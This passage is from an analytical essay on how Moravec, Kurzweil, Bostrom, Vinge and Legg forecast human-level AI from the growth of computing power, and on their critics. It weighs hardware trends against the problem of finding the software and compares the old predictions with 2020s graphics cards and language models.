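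The timing fits Moravec's view well, but the better text readers also used a different method, learning from examples. Moravec argued that faster machines had made this method worthwhile. A program had to be finely handcrafted to run at all on a 1 MIPS machine, but at 100 MIPS it could weigh its input against many hypotheses, with so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than "overburdened" programmers could. This mechanism is more specific than anything in his 1976 essay, and it explains how computation can replace some of the work of writing software. But the Sphinx II team still had to design the learning procedure and collect hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers.

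Moravec was also loose with some of the numbers. In the 1998 paper he gave Navlab's road following as an example of what 100 MIPS can do, but a year later he wrote that Navlab V's system ran on a 25 MIPS laptop. A factor of four hardly affects a forecast that spans a hundred-millionfold range, but it matters to the argument that particular abilities arrive at particular speeds.

### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

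Hanson began by asking whose computer determines how fast AI advances. If it is the typical researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it is the fastest computer available to any researcher, Moravec needed to show how fast such computers had been between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which combine thousands of small processors, before 1990.

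Moravec answered the second point from experience. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, and his desktop workstation already gave him 20. As for firing people, he calculated that taking the machines from 99% of AI sites would have given the other 1% a hundred times the computing power, or a lead of about seven years. But he thought the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic the plan would still have worked, since a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers is ten times as much for each.

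Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as 100 trillion operations per second "dumped on a few researchers overnight". He maintained that computing power was the pacing factor under the conditions of the time. Four days later he sent a small model to make his intuition explicit.

In the model a researcher costs $100,000 a year and so does a workstation. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about twenty halvings. If each researcher has *k* times the standard amount of computing, a machine is fast enough in about year

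20 − log₂ *k*.

| Researchers | Computing for each (*k*) | Year in which AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Spending on machines is $100 million a year in every case. Moravec left the saved salaries unspent. Spending them on computers too would bring the later dates forward by up to another year.

The dates hold only if the remaining researchers make all the discoveries the thousand would have made, and sooner. Moravec did not believe that ten people could. He wrote that computing had retraced the evolution of nervous systems about ten million times faster than nature because hundreds of thousands of workers had contributed to it. Many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Supercomputers also have less software and are less reliable than ordinary machines. Even if the ten succeeded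 in year 14, few people could afford an AI that cost $10 million a year, so most would have to wait several more years.

Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of people and machines produce in a year. Without one, the model doesn't penalize small teams. The model's formula gives year 10 when extended to a single researcher. Hanson added that if crowding never made researchers less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

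The exchange makes Moravec's position clearer than the paper does. His formula includes only hardware, and the condition attached to it covers all the software. He made his claim about the pace of progress for a field with roughly the researchers and budgets of 1998, and he rejected the idea that computers could replace nearly all of those researchers.

### Knowledge, structure and robots

Hanson also questioned Moravec's evidence from history. Progress had followed computing power in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought slow machines limited progress there. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how little their programs knew. If they were right, faster computers would not have helped them much, and Moravec had drawn his examples from the fields most favorable to his case.

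Moravec replied that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to skim intelligence off the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes (trillions of bytes) of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the pace of hardware would also govern the gathering of this knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but said that bigger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it. This largely concedes that hardware alone would not set the pace, because an industry's growth depends on customers and useful products as well as the price of computing.

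Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, was surprised that Moravec put so much emphasis on speed. Japan's fifth-generation computer project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, he wrote, "and not much came out of it". Duch regarded both speed and the proper structure of the machine as necessary. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while AI researchers had worked with computers about a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that computing power is necessary, which Duch had already granted. It does not show that computing power is enough, since a larger brain with no particular organization would not make a mouse intelligent.

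In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec described four generations of robots, each with more computing power and a new kind of software that would have to be developed. The first, at about 5,000 MIPS, would do simple chores by following programs people had written for each job. The second, at 100,000 MIPS, would learn from reward and punishment, and the third, at 5 million MIPS, would rehearse tasks in a simulated world. Building the simulators would be "a huge undertaking involving thousands of programmers and experience-gathering robots". The fourth, at 100 million MIPS, would add reasoning programs descended from those of conventional AI.

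If Moravec is right that more computing power leads to human-level abilities, robots should match one animal after another and finally people. He said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked particular skills when their computers were as powerful as a whole brain. The test is reasonable, but he did not say how long researchers should have to write the software once they have the hardware. Without a time limit, a missing skill could always mean that nobody had found the right program yet.

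### What $1,000 buys now

The forecast for supercomputers came true early. Moravec recorded that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. *Mind Children* had predicted that speed by 2010, for $10 million. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion in 2005, earlier than Moravec had forecast in 1998.

For cheap machines, the best comparison is with graphics cards, which contain thousands of small arithmetic units and which people now also use to run AI models. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, which cost $699 in 2017, could do about 11 trillion operations per second, so by this measure the 1988 forecast came true thirteen years early. The RTX 5080 went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999. Its 10,752 arithmetic units can each do two operations per cycle, and it runs at about 2.6 billion cycles per second,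 for a total of about 56 trillion operations per second. That is more than five times the target in *Mind Children* and a little over half the 1998 target.

Adjusting for inflation also makes the later forecast look better. Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) calls the prediction of 10 trillion operations for $1,000 "remarkably accurate" and converts $1,000 in 1998 to about $2,229 today. Nvidia's RTX 5090 can do about 105 trillion operations per second and had a list price of $1,999 in 2025, not including the rest of the computer.

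The result is less impressive if one counts instructions on a general-purpose processor, as Moravec did. A desktop processor with sixteen cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, executes 0.32 trillion instructions per second, about 1/300 of the 1998 target. Graphics cards reach full speed only when thousands of units can do the same kind of work at once, and Moravec knew from the Connection Machine how much speed a program can lose when it does not fit such hardware. But he based his whole estimate on finding edges in a million-pixel image, which suits a graphics card very well. Neural networks also suit it, because they consist mostly of multiplications on large tables of numbers.

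Memory has fallen much further behind. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, so a machine equivalent to the brain would need 100 million megabytes. He found it reassuring that this matched the usual ratio of one megabyte for each MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less than Moravec's estimate.

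In 2026 Moravec, then 77, gave his first interview in many years. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he thinks AI is broadly on schedule but that he had been wrong about the software. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities. Neural networks, which develop their abilities from data, had seemed to him to imitate a structure that nobody understood. In 1991 he listed them among the fads of the previous decade, and in 1998 he told Sandberg that more specialized designs seemed "much superior for robots". His hardware forecast did not depend on which method would succeed, and it did not help him pick the one that did.

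## Kurzweil on computing prices and the software of intelligence

Ray Kurzweil, like Moravec, used the falling price of computation to predict when human-level AI would arrive. He added a general law to explain why the price keeps falling. He was also more specific about the software, which he expected researchers to get by learning how the human brain works. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 depends on both the software and the price of computation, while his best-known date, 2045 for the singularity, depends only on the price.

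### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described biological evolution and technology as one long process in which the products of each stage speed up the next. For example, engineers design chips on computers, so faster computers help them produce even faster ones. People also spend more on improving computers as computers become better value, and Kurzweil argued that this makes the rate of growth itself rise.

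Kurzweil expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019, when the parts of a chip would be only a few atoms wide, but he thought a new technique would then take over. By his count, this had already happened four times, as manufacturers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

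Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought with each, adjusted for inflation. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Kurzweil also gave a small mathematical model, in which *V* is the computing speed that a dollar buys and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that the knowledge people gain each year is proportional to *V*. Knowledge then grows by a fixed percentage a year. If total spending on computers also grows by a fixed percentage a year, and people learn in proportion to all the computing they buy, the percentage by which knowledge grows rises exponentially. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth.

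He made a mistake in the algebra. The formula he derived has time squared in the exponent, which gives growth that is faster than exponential but much slower than his assumptions imply. This does not affect his dates, which match a separate formula that he fitted to the data on actual machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^*g*, where *g* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

It gives about 2.5 billion for 2000 and about 10¹⁶, or ten million billion, for 2023.

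The model's weak point is the assumption that more computing always brings proportionally more knowledge. Engineers might instead find each improvement harder than the last. The equations also don't ensure that a new technique will be ready when the old one fails. Kurzweil based that expectation on the historical record of four changes of technique in one industry.

### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

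In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil dated the singularity by comparing the computing power of machines with that of people. He put the human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's later figure. Ten billion people would therefore have a combined 10²⁶ calculations per second. AI Impacts reconstructed the rest of the calculation, which requires only two more quantities, the price of computation and the amount people spend on it.

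| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computation per year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Calculations per second added each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times as much |

A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each figure in the third row is a billion times the one in the first. Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected machines to have a billion times humanity's capacity. He considered the early 2030s too soon because machines would then only match humanity's capacity, which he thought would not expand intelligence enough.

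Software does not appear anywhere in this calculation. If every machine in the table ran payroll programs, the numbers would be the same.

AI Impacts found other gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He did not explain why a billionfold advantage would transform the world when equality would not. He compared the capacity of all human brains with one year's output of computers instead of all the computers in use, though this matters little if machines last only a few years. He also argued that machines have advantages over brains, such as accuracy and the ability to run at full capacity all the time, but these do not necessarily make a machine better overall.

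The 2045 date requires a bold assumption about prices. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. In 2001, Kurzweil had reported a doubling time of about a year. Steady exponential growth would therefore be too slow, and the rate of growth would have to keep rising steeply.

His figures also changed between the two texts. In 2001 he expected $1,000 of computing to match about a thousand brains by 2030 and all of humanity by about 2049. In the 2005 calculation, $1,000 of computing matches only ten brains in the early 2030s but matches all of humanity several years sooner. Kurzweil often pointed out that large errors in such estimates shift the dates by only a few years. That is true if growth is as fast as he assumed, so the dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate.

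### What Kurzweil said about software

Kurzweil repeatedly rejected the sufficiency claim elsewhere, although the calculation taken by itself looks like that claim, since he moved directly from hardware to a transformation of civilization. In his 1999 letter about Searle's review, he called adequate computing power necessary but not sufficient. In the 2001 essay he wrote that matching the brain's computing capacity "will not automatically produce human levels of capability", and that the software was "also critical". He repeated the phrase "necessary but not sufficient" that July, in a reply to another critic, and again in 2005. By then he considered the software "even more critical" than the hardware.

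In the 2005 book, Kurzweil expected hardware equal to the brain to cost about $1,000 by around 2020 and the software to take about a decade longer. He concluded that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by that year.

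A delay of ten years is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardware alone is enough. Kurzweil's view is closer to the pacing claim, but he has an unusual explanation of how faster computers lead to the software. He thought they would speed up the study of the brain by letting researchers process more detailed scans and run larger simulations.

### Copying the brain's methods

Kurzweil called the brain the best available example of an intelligent process and joked that nobody had copyrighted it yet. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce its design, but researchers could study it directly.

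They would begin by scanning the brain. In 2001 researchers could already freeze a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them, though not nearly fast enough to map a whole human brain. MRI machines and similar scanners could image a living brain from outside, but in less detail. Kurzweil expected the best pictures to come from nanobots, robots the size of blood cells. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, record the neurons around them and send the results out by radio. He first expected this technology by around 2030, then moved the date to the 2020s in the 2005 book.

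Researchers would then turn the scans into working models, one brain region at a time. Kurzweil's favorite example was Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Watts's software could locate and identify sounds, and when he connected it to a speech recognizer, the combined system could pick out one speaker against background noise. Once researchers understood the method each region used, they could improve it, run it on electronics millions of times faster than neurons, and combine it with techniques AI researchers had invented themselves.

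Kurzweil did not think anyone would have to copy every connection in the brain. By his estimate, a complete record of one brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the human genome contains only about a billion. He estimated that removing the repetition from the genome would leave about a hundred million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. The genome is too small to specify each connection separately, so the brain must start from a much simpler design, with patterns that repeat many times, and get most of its detail from experience.

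This is a good reason to think that the design is short. It is weak evidence of how hard the design is to find, because a short program can be very difficult to work out from its results. A genome also acts inside a growing embryo, whose chemistry supplies much that the genome does not specify.

Kurzweil based his timing on trends in neuroscience. He wrote that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans and models were also doubling about once a year, and that models followed closely behind the data. AI Impacts objected that he never compared this progress with progress in hardware or measured it in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. There is also no reason to expect understanding to double whenever the data does, because a sharper scan shows smaller structures without explaining what they do.

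### Searle and the missing formulas

In his 1999 review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books, Searle also quoted Kurzweil's estimate of how long it would take to discover the formulas behind intelligence. Kurzweil wrote that evolution had taken a few billion years, that people had made "a good start" in a few thousand, and that they would probably finish in a few more decades.

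Searle questioned whether computers understand anything, rather than attacking that estimate, which has no calculation behind it. He imagined a man who does not know chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that stand for chess positions, and he uses the book to choose which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he wins his games without ever learning that he is playing chess.

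Moravec defended Kurzweil in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*. He called the older version of this argument, about a man who answers questions in Chinese, "hoary", and thought it revealed a gap between the intuitions of traditional Western philosophy and the findings of the new sciences of mind.

AGI does not depend on who was right about this, because the man in Searle's room wins at chess either way. Searle also wrote that people would have to find out how the brain produces consciousness before they could build a conscious machine, much as they had built artificial hearts, and that Moore's law did not help them do this. Except for the claim about Moore's law, this is close to Kurzweil's plan for the software of intelligence, which also starts with finding out how the brain works. The two men disagreed about how soon anyone would know enough.

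### Lanier and the slow progress of software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made a more practical objection in his essay *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He argued that software was not improving the way hardware was. As chips got faster, programs became larger and slower and used up the gains. Large programs were also brittle, so a small mistake could stop them from working.

In *One Half of an Argument*, published on the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) replied that people were romanticizing old software. He compared two speech recognition programs. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and understood normal speech.

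The improvement is real, but much of it could be due to hardware, because the later program ran on a far faster computer. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better methods.

Kurzweil also cited programmers' productivity as evidence. He had been writing software for forty years, and he said that three or four people could now do in a few months what a dozen or more would have needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. He estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year.

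This estimate supports Lanier's argument more than Kurzweil's. Over thirty years, a doubling every six years makes programmers 32 times as productive, while a doubling every year increases processor performance per dollar about a billion times. If people had to write the software for AGI by hand, it would lag far behind the hardware. Kurzweil's forecast therefore needed another source of software, and in the same reply he said the brain would show people how to program intelligence. He expected detailed models of all its several hundred regions within thirty years and considered this a conservative forecast.

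Kurzweil had a better answer to the complaint about brittleness. People in his own field, pattern recognition, mostly used self-organizing methods, such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, which could behave in complex ways their designers had not predicted. A system could therefore become more complex without programmers having to write all of it and get every line right. He warned that such methods were not "an easy short cut" to intelligence, and wrote that copying the brain was not the only route to AGI.

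### McDermott, Goertzel and a brain nobody understands

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, reviewed Kurzweil's case in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). According to Proulx's (2007) summary of Goertzel's article, McDermott objected that Kurzweil had not proved that the singularity was coming, that machines could not increase their own abilities without limit, and that people would still not understand intelligence even if they copied a brain into a computer.

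McDermott's point about understanding is the most damaging of these to Kurzweil's route. A perfect copy of a brain would presumably be as intelligent as the original, but it would be no better understood. Researchers who could only copy a brain would not know how to improve it or build the simpler, more efficient version that Kurzweil expected.

Goertzel summed up the route as scanning brains, emulating them, studying the emulations, and then building AGI systems that can improve themselves. This way, people do not need to understand the brain before they copy it. A software copy would also be much easier to study than a living brain, because a researcher could record every neuron at once, switch off a region, restore the original state and try again. This is a reasonable reply to McDermott, but it makes the software depend on a complete working emulation, which is much harder to build than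 the region-by-region models that Kurzweil preferred.

The objection to unlimited growth matters less here, because a machine can reach human level without improving forever. Goertzel thought predictions about AGI were too uncertain for anything close to proof. He recommended that experts work through a range of scenarios, from steady progress to a dead end, with Kurzweil's as one of many.

Goertzel was sympathetic to Kurzweil but thought him too confident, and wanted his forecast dates to come with confidence intervals. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used Kurzweil's 1999 predictions as one of five case studies and similarly concluded that forecasters in general should express more uncertainty.

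Goertzel also thought AGI might arrive without brain emulation. He proposed connecting learning programs to characters in virtual worlds, such as talking parrots in the online game world Second Life. The parrots would learn language from thousands of human players, and their designers would build in a motivation to use it correctly. He thought such systems could become highly capable before anyone had emulated a human brain.

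### Allen and Greaves on complexity

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They wrote that running existing software faster is not enough, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011). Kurzweil had been saying much the same for years, but they disagreed with him about how quickly anyone could produce better software.

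According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, people could get the software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

They argued that neuroscience advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries such as the finding that the adult brain can reorganize itself, rather than along a smooth exponential curve. They also described a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. If so, progress in understanding could slow even as scanners get faster and databases grow.

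Copying a brain would still require understanding how it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes a comparison with a bird. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also have to know "how everything functions together". Similarly, a map of a brain's connections does not include the rules by which each neuron responds to its inputs.

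Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. In the opening, which the blog post *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) reprints, he complained that Allen did not appear to have read the 2005 book. Kurzweil had written it partly to answer people who thought hardware was growing exponentially while software was "stuck in the mud".

To show that software was improving, Kurzweil cited a 2010 report by advisers to the US president. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is much stronger evidence than the speech programs, because it separates the two sources of improvement. But the new algorithms solved the same kind of problem faster, and people already knew in 1988 exactly what counted as a solution to it. They don't know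 that for general intelligence.

Kurzweil responded to the complexity brake by repeating his argument from the genome. If evolution had shaped every structure in the brain separately, the genome would need to hold far more information than it does. This answers the fear that the brain's complexity has no end, but we can't infer from it whether scientists would take twenty years or two hundred to find the underlying patterns.

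AI Impacts concluded that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to settle the matter, and that people with as much expertise disagreed with them. With hindsight, Allen and Greaves were right to doubt that neuroscience would soon supply the software, but too quick to dismiss building it from scratch. They saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially, yet within a few years of their article neural networks were improving very fast, without any complete theory of the brain.

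### What $1,000 bought

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his forecast dates of 2029 and 2045 and updated his figures for the price of computation. He reported that by 2023 a dollar bought about 130 billion calculations per second, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. His 2001 formula had given about 10¹⁶ for the same year, roughly eighty times as much. Consumer hardware is somewhat further behind, as the $999 graphics card of 2025 mentioned earlier does about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second. The comparison is fair to Kurzweil because the formula already assumed that later machines would do the less demanding kind of calculation that neural networks need.

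Kurzweil's figures also show that computing power per dollar grew more slowly than his old formula implied. He wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as when he published *The Singularity Is Near*. The formula implies a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023. The actual doubling time was therefore about sixteen months, compared with about twelve under the formula, which would have shortened it further in later years. Computation kept getting cheaper exponentially, but the rate did not rise as it should have under the law of accelerating returns.

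If the doubling time stays at sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2031. It will buy the 10²⁶ that Kurzweil needs for the singularity in about 2076, some three decades after his date of 2045.

It matters much less for human-level AI. In 2005 Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and a $1,000 machine had reached the low end by 2023. He was also right that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ early in the 2010s, as Japan's K computer did in 2011. What $1,000 could buy turned out to be a poor guide to how much computing power AI developers could use. Companies now spend billions of dollars on computers for AI, so they did not have to wait until a household could afford hardware that matched the brain.

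### Software learned from text

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learned mainly from enormous amounts of text, not from brain scans. Nobody has sent nanobots through a person's capillaries to map the brain. In October 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. By Kurzweil's count, a human brain has about 700,000 times as many.

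Kurzweil could answer that neural networks are copied from the brain, and in the 2024 book he presents deep learning as a way of re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. But the resemblance is loose: designers took from neuroscience the general idea of simple units that pass signals through adjustable connections, which researchers already had in the 1940s and 1950s. The designers did not need the detailed models of several hundred brain regions that Kurzweil expected to come first.

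He came closer in a much less noticed passage of the 2001 essay. Before turning to the brain, he suggested that people could teach computers to understand language by using large neural networks together with other methods. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read "all of the world's literature". This is recognizably what happened, except that Kurzweil thought computers would learn to understand language first and then acquire knowledge by reading. Language models learned both together, by predicting the next word in a huge collection of writing. But he gave the idea only a paragraph, and he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario".

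In the 2024 book, Kurzweil credits cheaper computation with making many-layered neural networks practical, decades after researchers first proposed the basic idea. This fits the pacing claim. But he did not think computation would be enough by itself. When The Guardian asked him in June 2024 what AI needed to reach human level by 2029, he listed more computing power, which he expected to improve memory and common-sense reasoning, better algorithms, and more data.

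## What other early proponents of general AI said

Like Moravec and Kurzweil, Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, forecast AGI from the growth of computing power before large language models existed. Nearly all of these writers said that somebody would also have to find the software. They disagreed about where it would come from and how much help faster computers would be.

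### Eder and Vinge

Armstrong chose the quotations in *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* to show people moving straight from Moore's law to AI. The one closest to the sufficiency claim is from a writer named Eder, who wrote in 1994 that computers weren't "terribly smart" because the brain had about a million times their raw power. Eder expected that power to double every two years or so, which would let computers match the brain in about forty years.

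Armstrong's readers disagreed about whether this was a forecast of AI. One thought Eder was only talking about "sheer power". Another asked what power a brain has if not intelligence, and a third answered that it has processing power, which produces intelligence only with the right software. But by writing "because", Eder attributed the lack of intelligence entirely to the lack of power. The quotation is two sentences long, with a gap in the middle, so it is weak evidence of what Eder thought about software.

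In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his forecast on a hardware trend taken from *Mind Children*, but he was forecasting greater-than-human intelligence by any of four routes, only one of which was AI. In the other three, a large computer network might "wake up" along with its users, people might become superhumanly intelligent by working very closely with computers, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

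Vinge thought that using computers to make people more intelligent was probably much easier than building pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". This approach does not require a program for general intelligence, because the person already has it. Vinge could therefore base his forecast on hardware and still expect the software for AI to be difficult to write.

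Vinge's scenario of a network that wakes up is closer to the claim that more computation is enough, since nobody designs the network's intelligence. He wrote that the event might surprise even the researchers involved, and he imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He didn't explain how a network would begin to think.

He also described how his forecast might fail. Single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, or Searle and Penrose might be right that machines cannot think. In either case, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate its increasingly complex design. People would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". The first possibility is compatible with the sufficiency claim, because the computers would still be too weak, but if Searle or Penrose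 were right, no amount of speed would help.

Armstrong and colleagues describe another argument from hardware progress to AI, one that doesn't involve the brain. Transistor counts, disk sizes, network capacity and pixels per dollar have all grown exponentially, so one might put AI in the same group and expect it to grow exponentially too. They point out that people who argue this way rarely justify the grouping. It is hard to justify because each of the other trends has a unit of measurement, while general intelligence had no agreed unit.

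### Bostrom's two estimates and the source of the software

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, wrote that "Superintelligence requires software as well as hardware", and gave each its own estimate.

To estimate the hardware needed, he multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the result, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷ operations per second and treated it as roughly an upper limit. His lower figure was Moravec's 10¹⁴. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speed doubled every twelve or eighteen months. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for such machines.

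For the software, Bostrom doubted the approach of Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than a decade entering facts and rules by hand. He preferred a neural network that would learn as a child does. It would need the right learning rules, a suitable starting structure, and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already supply. He thought that the brain might use only two or three learning rules and that scientists were close to knowing them.

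Bostrom was more worried about the starting structure. If every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, researchers would have to work out each circuit separately. But he gave evidence that the cortex is more flexible than that. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use the visual cortex to read Braille. He made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

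Whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than people but lack abstract language, so he concluded that a large cortex is apparently "not sufficient for human intelligence". He thought the missing ingredient might be small, perhaps just a drive to learn about abstract relationships, but adding more cortex would not supply it.

Bostrom relied much more on hardware to explain why AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. Like Moravec, he blamed computers that were no more powerful than insects' nervous systems. He argued that once hardware matched the human brain, the cause of the past failure would be gone. This goes too far, because even if weak computers were enough to guarantee failure, they may not have been the only obstacle. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower estimate and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in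 general AI. This didn't refute his forecast, because it was well within the ten years he had allowed for researchers to get such machines. In 2008 he added that he thought superintelligence was less likely than not to arrive by 2033.

Bostrom was also wrong about the learning method. He wrote that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. Developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. He was right to expect the software to come from learning, but researchers didn't need a more brain-like learning rule first.

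Bostrom did treat hardware as sufficient in one case, after someone has built AGI. A human-level program would think twice as fast on a processor twice as fast. After a few more doublings in speed, it would be what he called a weak superintelligence, even if nobody had improved the program.

*When Machines Outsmart Humans*, a later article by Bostrom, treats hardware and software as separate questions. He considered it almost certain that computers would match the brain's processing power well before 2050. "This leaves the software problem," he wrote, which he thought was harder to analyze rigorously. He added that this difficulty applies equally to people who feel sure that AI will fail.

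### Legg on searching for programs

Legg (2009) thought that computers were already becoming fast enough for AGI. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he predicted that the fastest supercomputer would do about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second by 2020. (The American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022.) He concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to make AGI impossible, and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms".

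He still expected faster computers to help. People could use them to search through more programs, and the program they were looking for could be less efficient. There are usually many more slow ways to do something than fast ones, so a search that accepts slower programs has more targets.

Suppose a team can test 1,000 programs a year, and one program in a million is intelligent enough and fast enough to be useful. The team then gets a computer 100 times as fast. Suppose also that allowing programs to use ten times as much computation makes ten times as many of them acceptable.

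| | Programs tested per year | Share acceptable | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old computer | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 years |
| New computer, same efficiency required | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 years |
| New computer, less efficient programs accepted | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 year |
| The same, but each test takes ten times as much computation | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 years |

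The expected number of successes is the number of tests multiplied by the share of programs that would pass. The two effects therefore multiply, so in the third row, a hundredfold gain and a tenfold gain together make the wait a thousand times shorter.

The last row shows a limit on this argument. Inefficient programs can take more computation to test, which can cancel the benefit of accepting them. The full benefit requires tests that use little computation, such as short tasks that quickly eliminate most of the bad programs.

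Legg expected researchers to narrow the search with hints from neuroscience rather than test programs at random. For example, the brain appears to use a known method of learning from rewards, which suggests that this method can be part of a working AGI. As such hints accumulate, he told a reader, the space known to contain a working design "contracts exponentially". He thought that researchers could search a larger space with more computation, but would have less to search as they learned more.

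One of Armstrong's readers added a third effect to Legg's two. A search may find better search methods, which eliminate more of the useless programs, and this process can repeat. Another reader argued that if hardware had stayed at the level of the 1970s, even the most efficient algorithms people could find for human-level AI would plausibly have needed too much computation to experiment with. That reader concluded that hardware is important but "on its own isn't sufficient", which is also Legg's position.

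Legg did not expect neuroscientists to explain the cortex soon enough to be of much use. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce systems that could fill the cortex's role, and one of his candidates was the deep belief network, an early kind of deep neural network. He had read that graphics cards made training large networks of this kind about 100 times faster. He thought the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025. His average estimate was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

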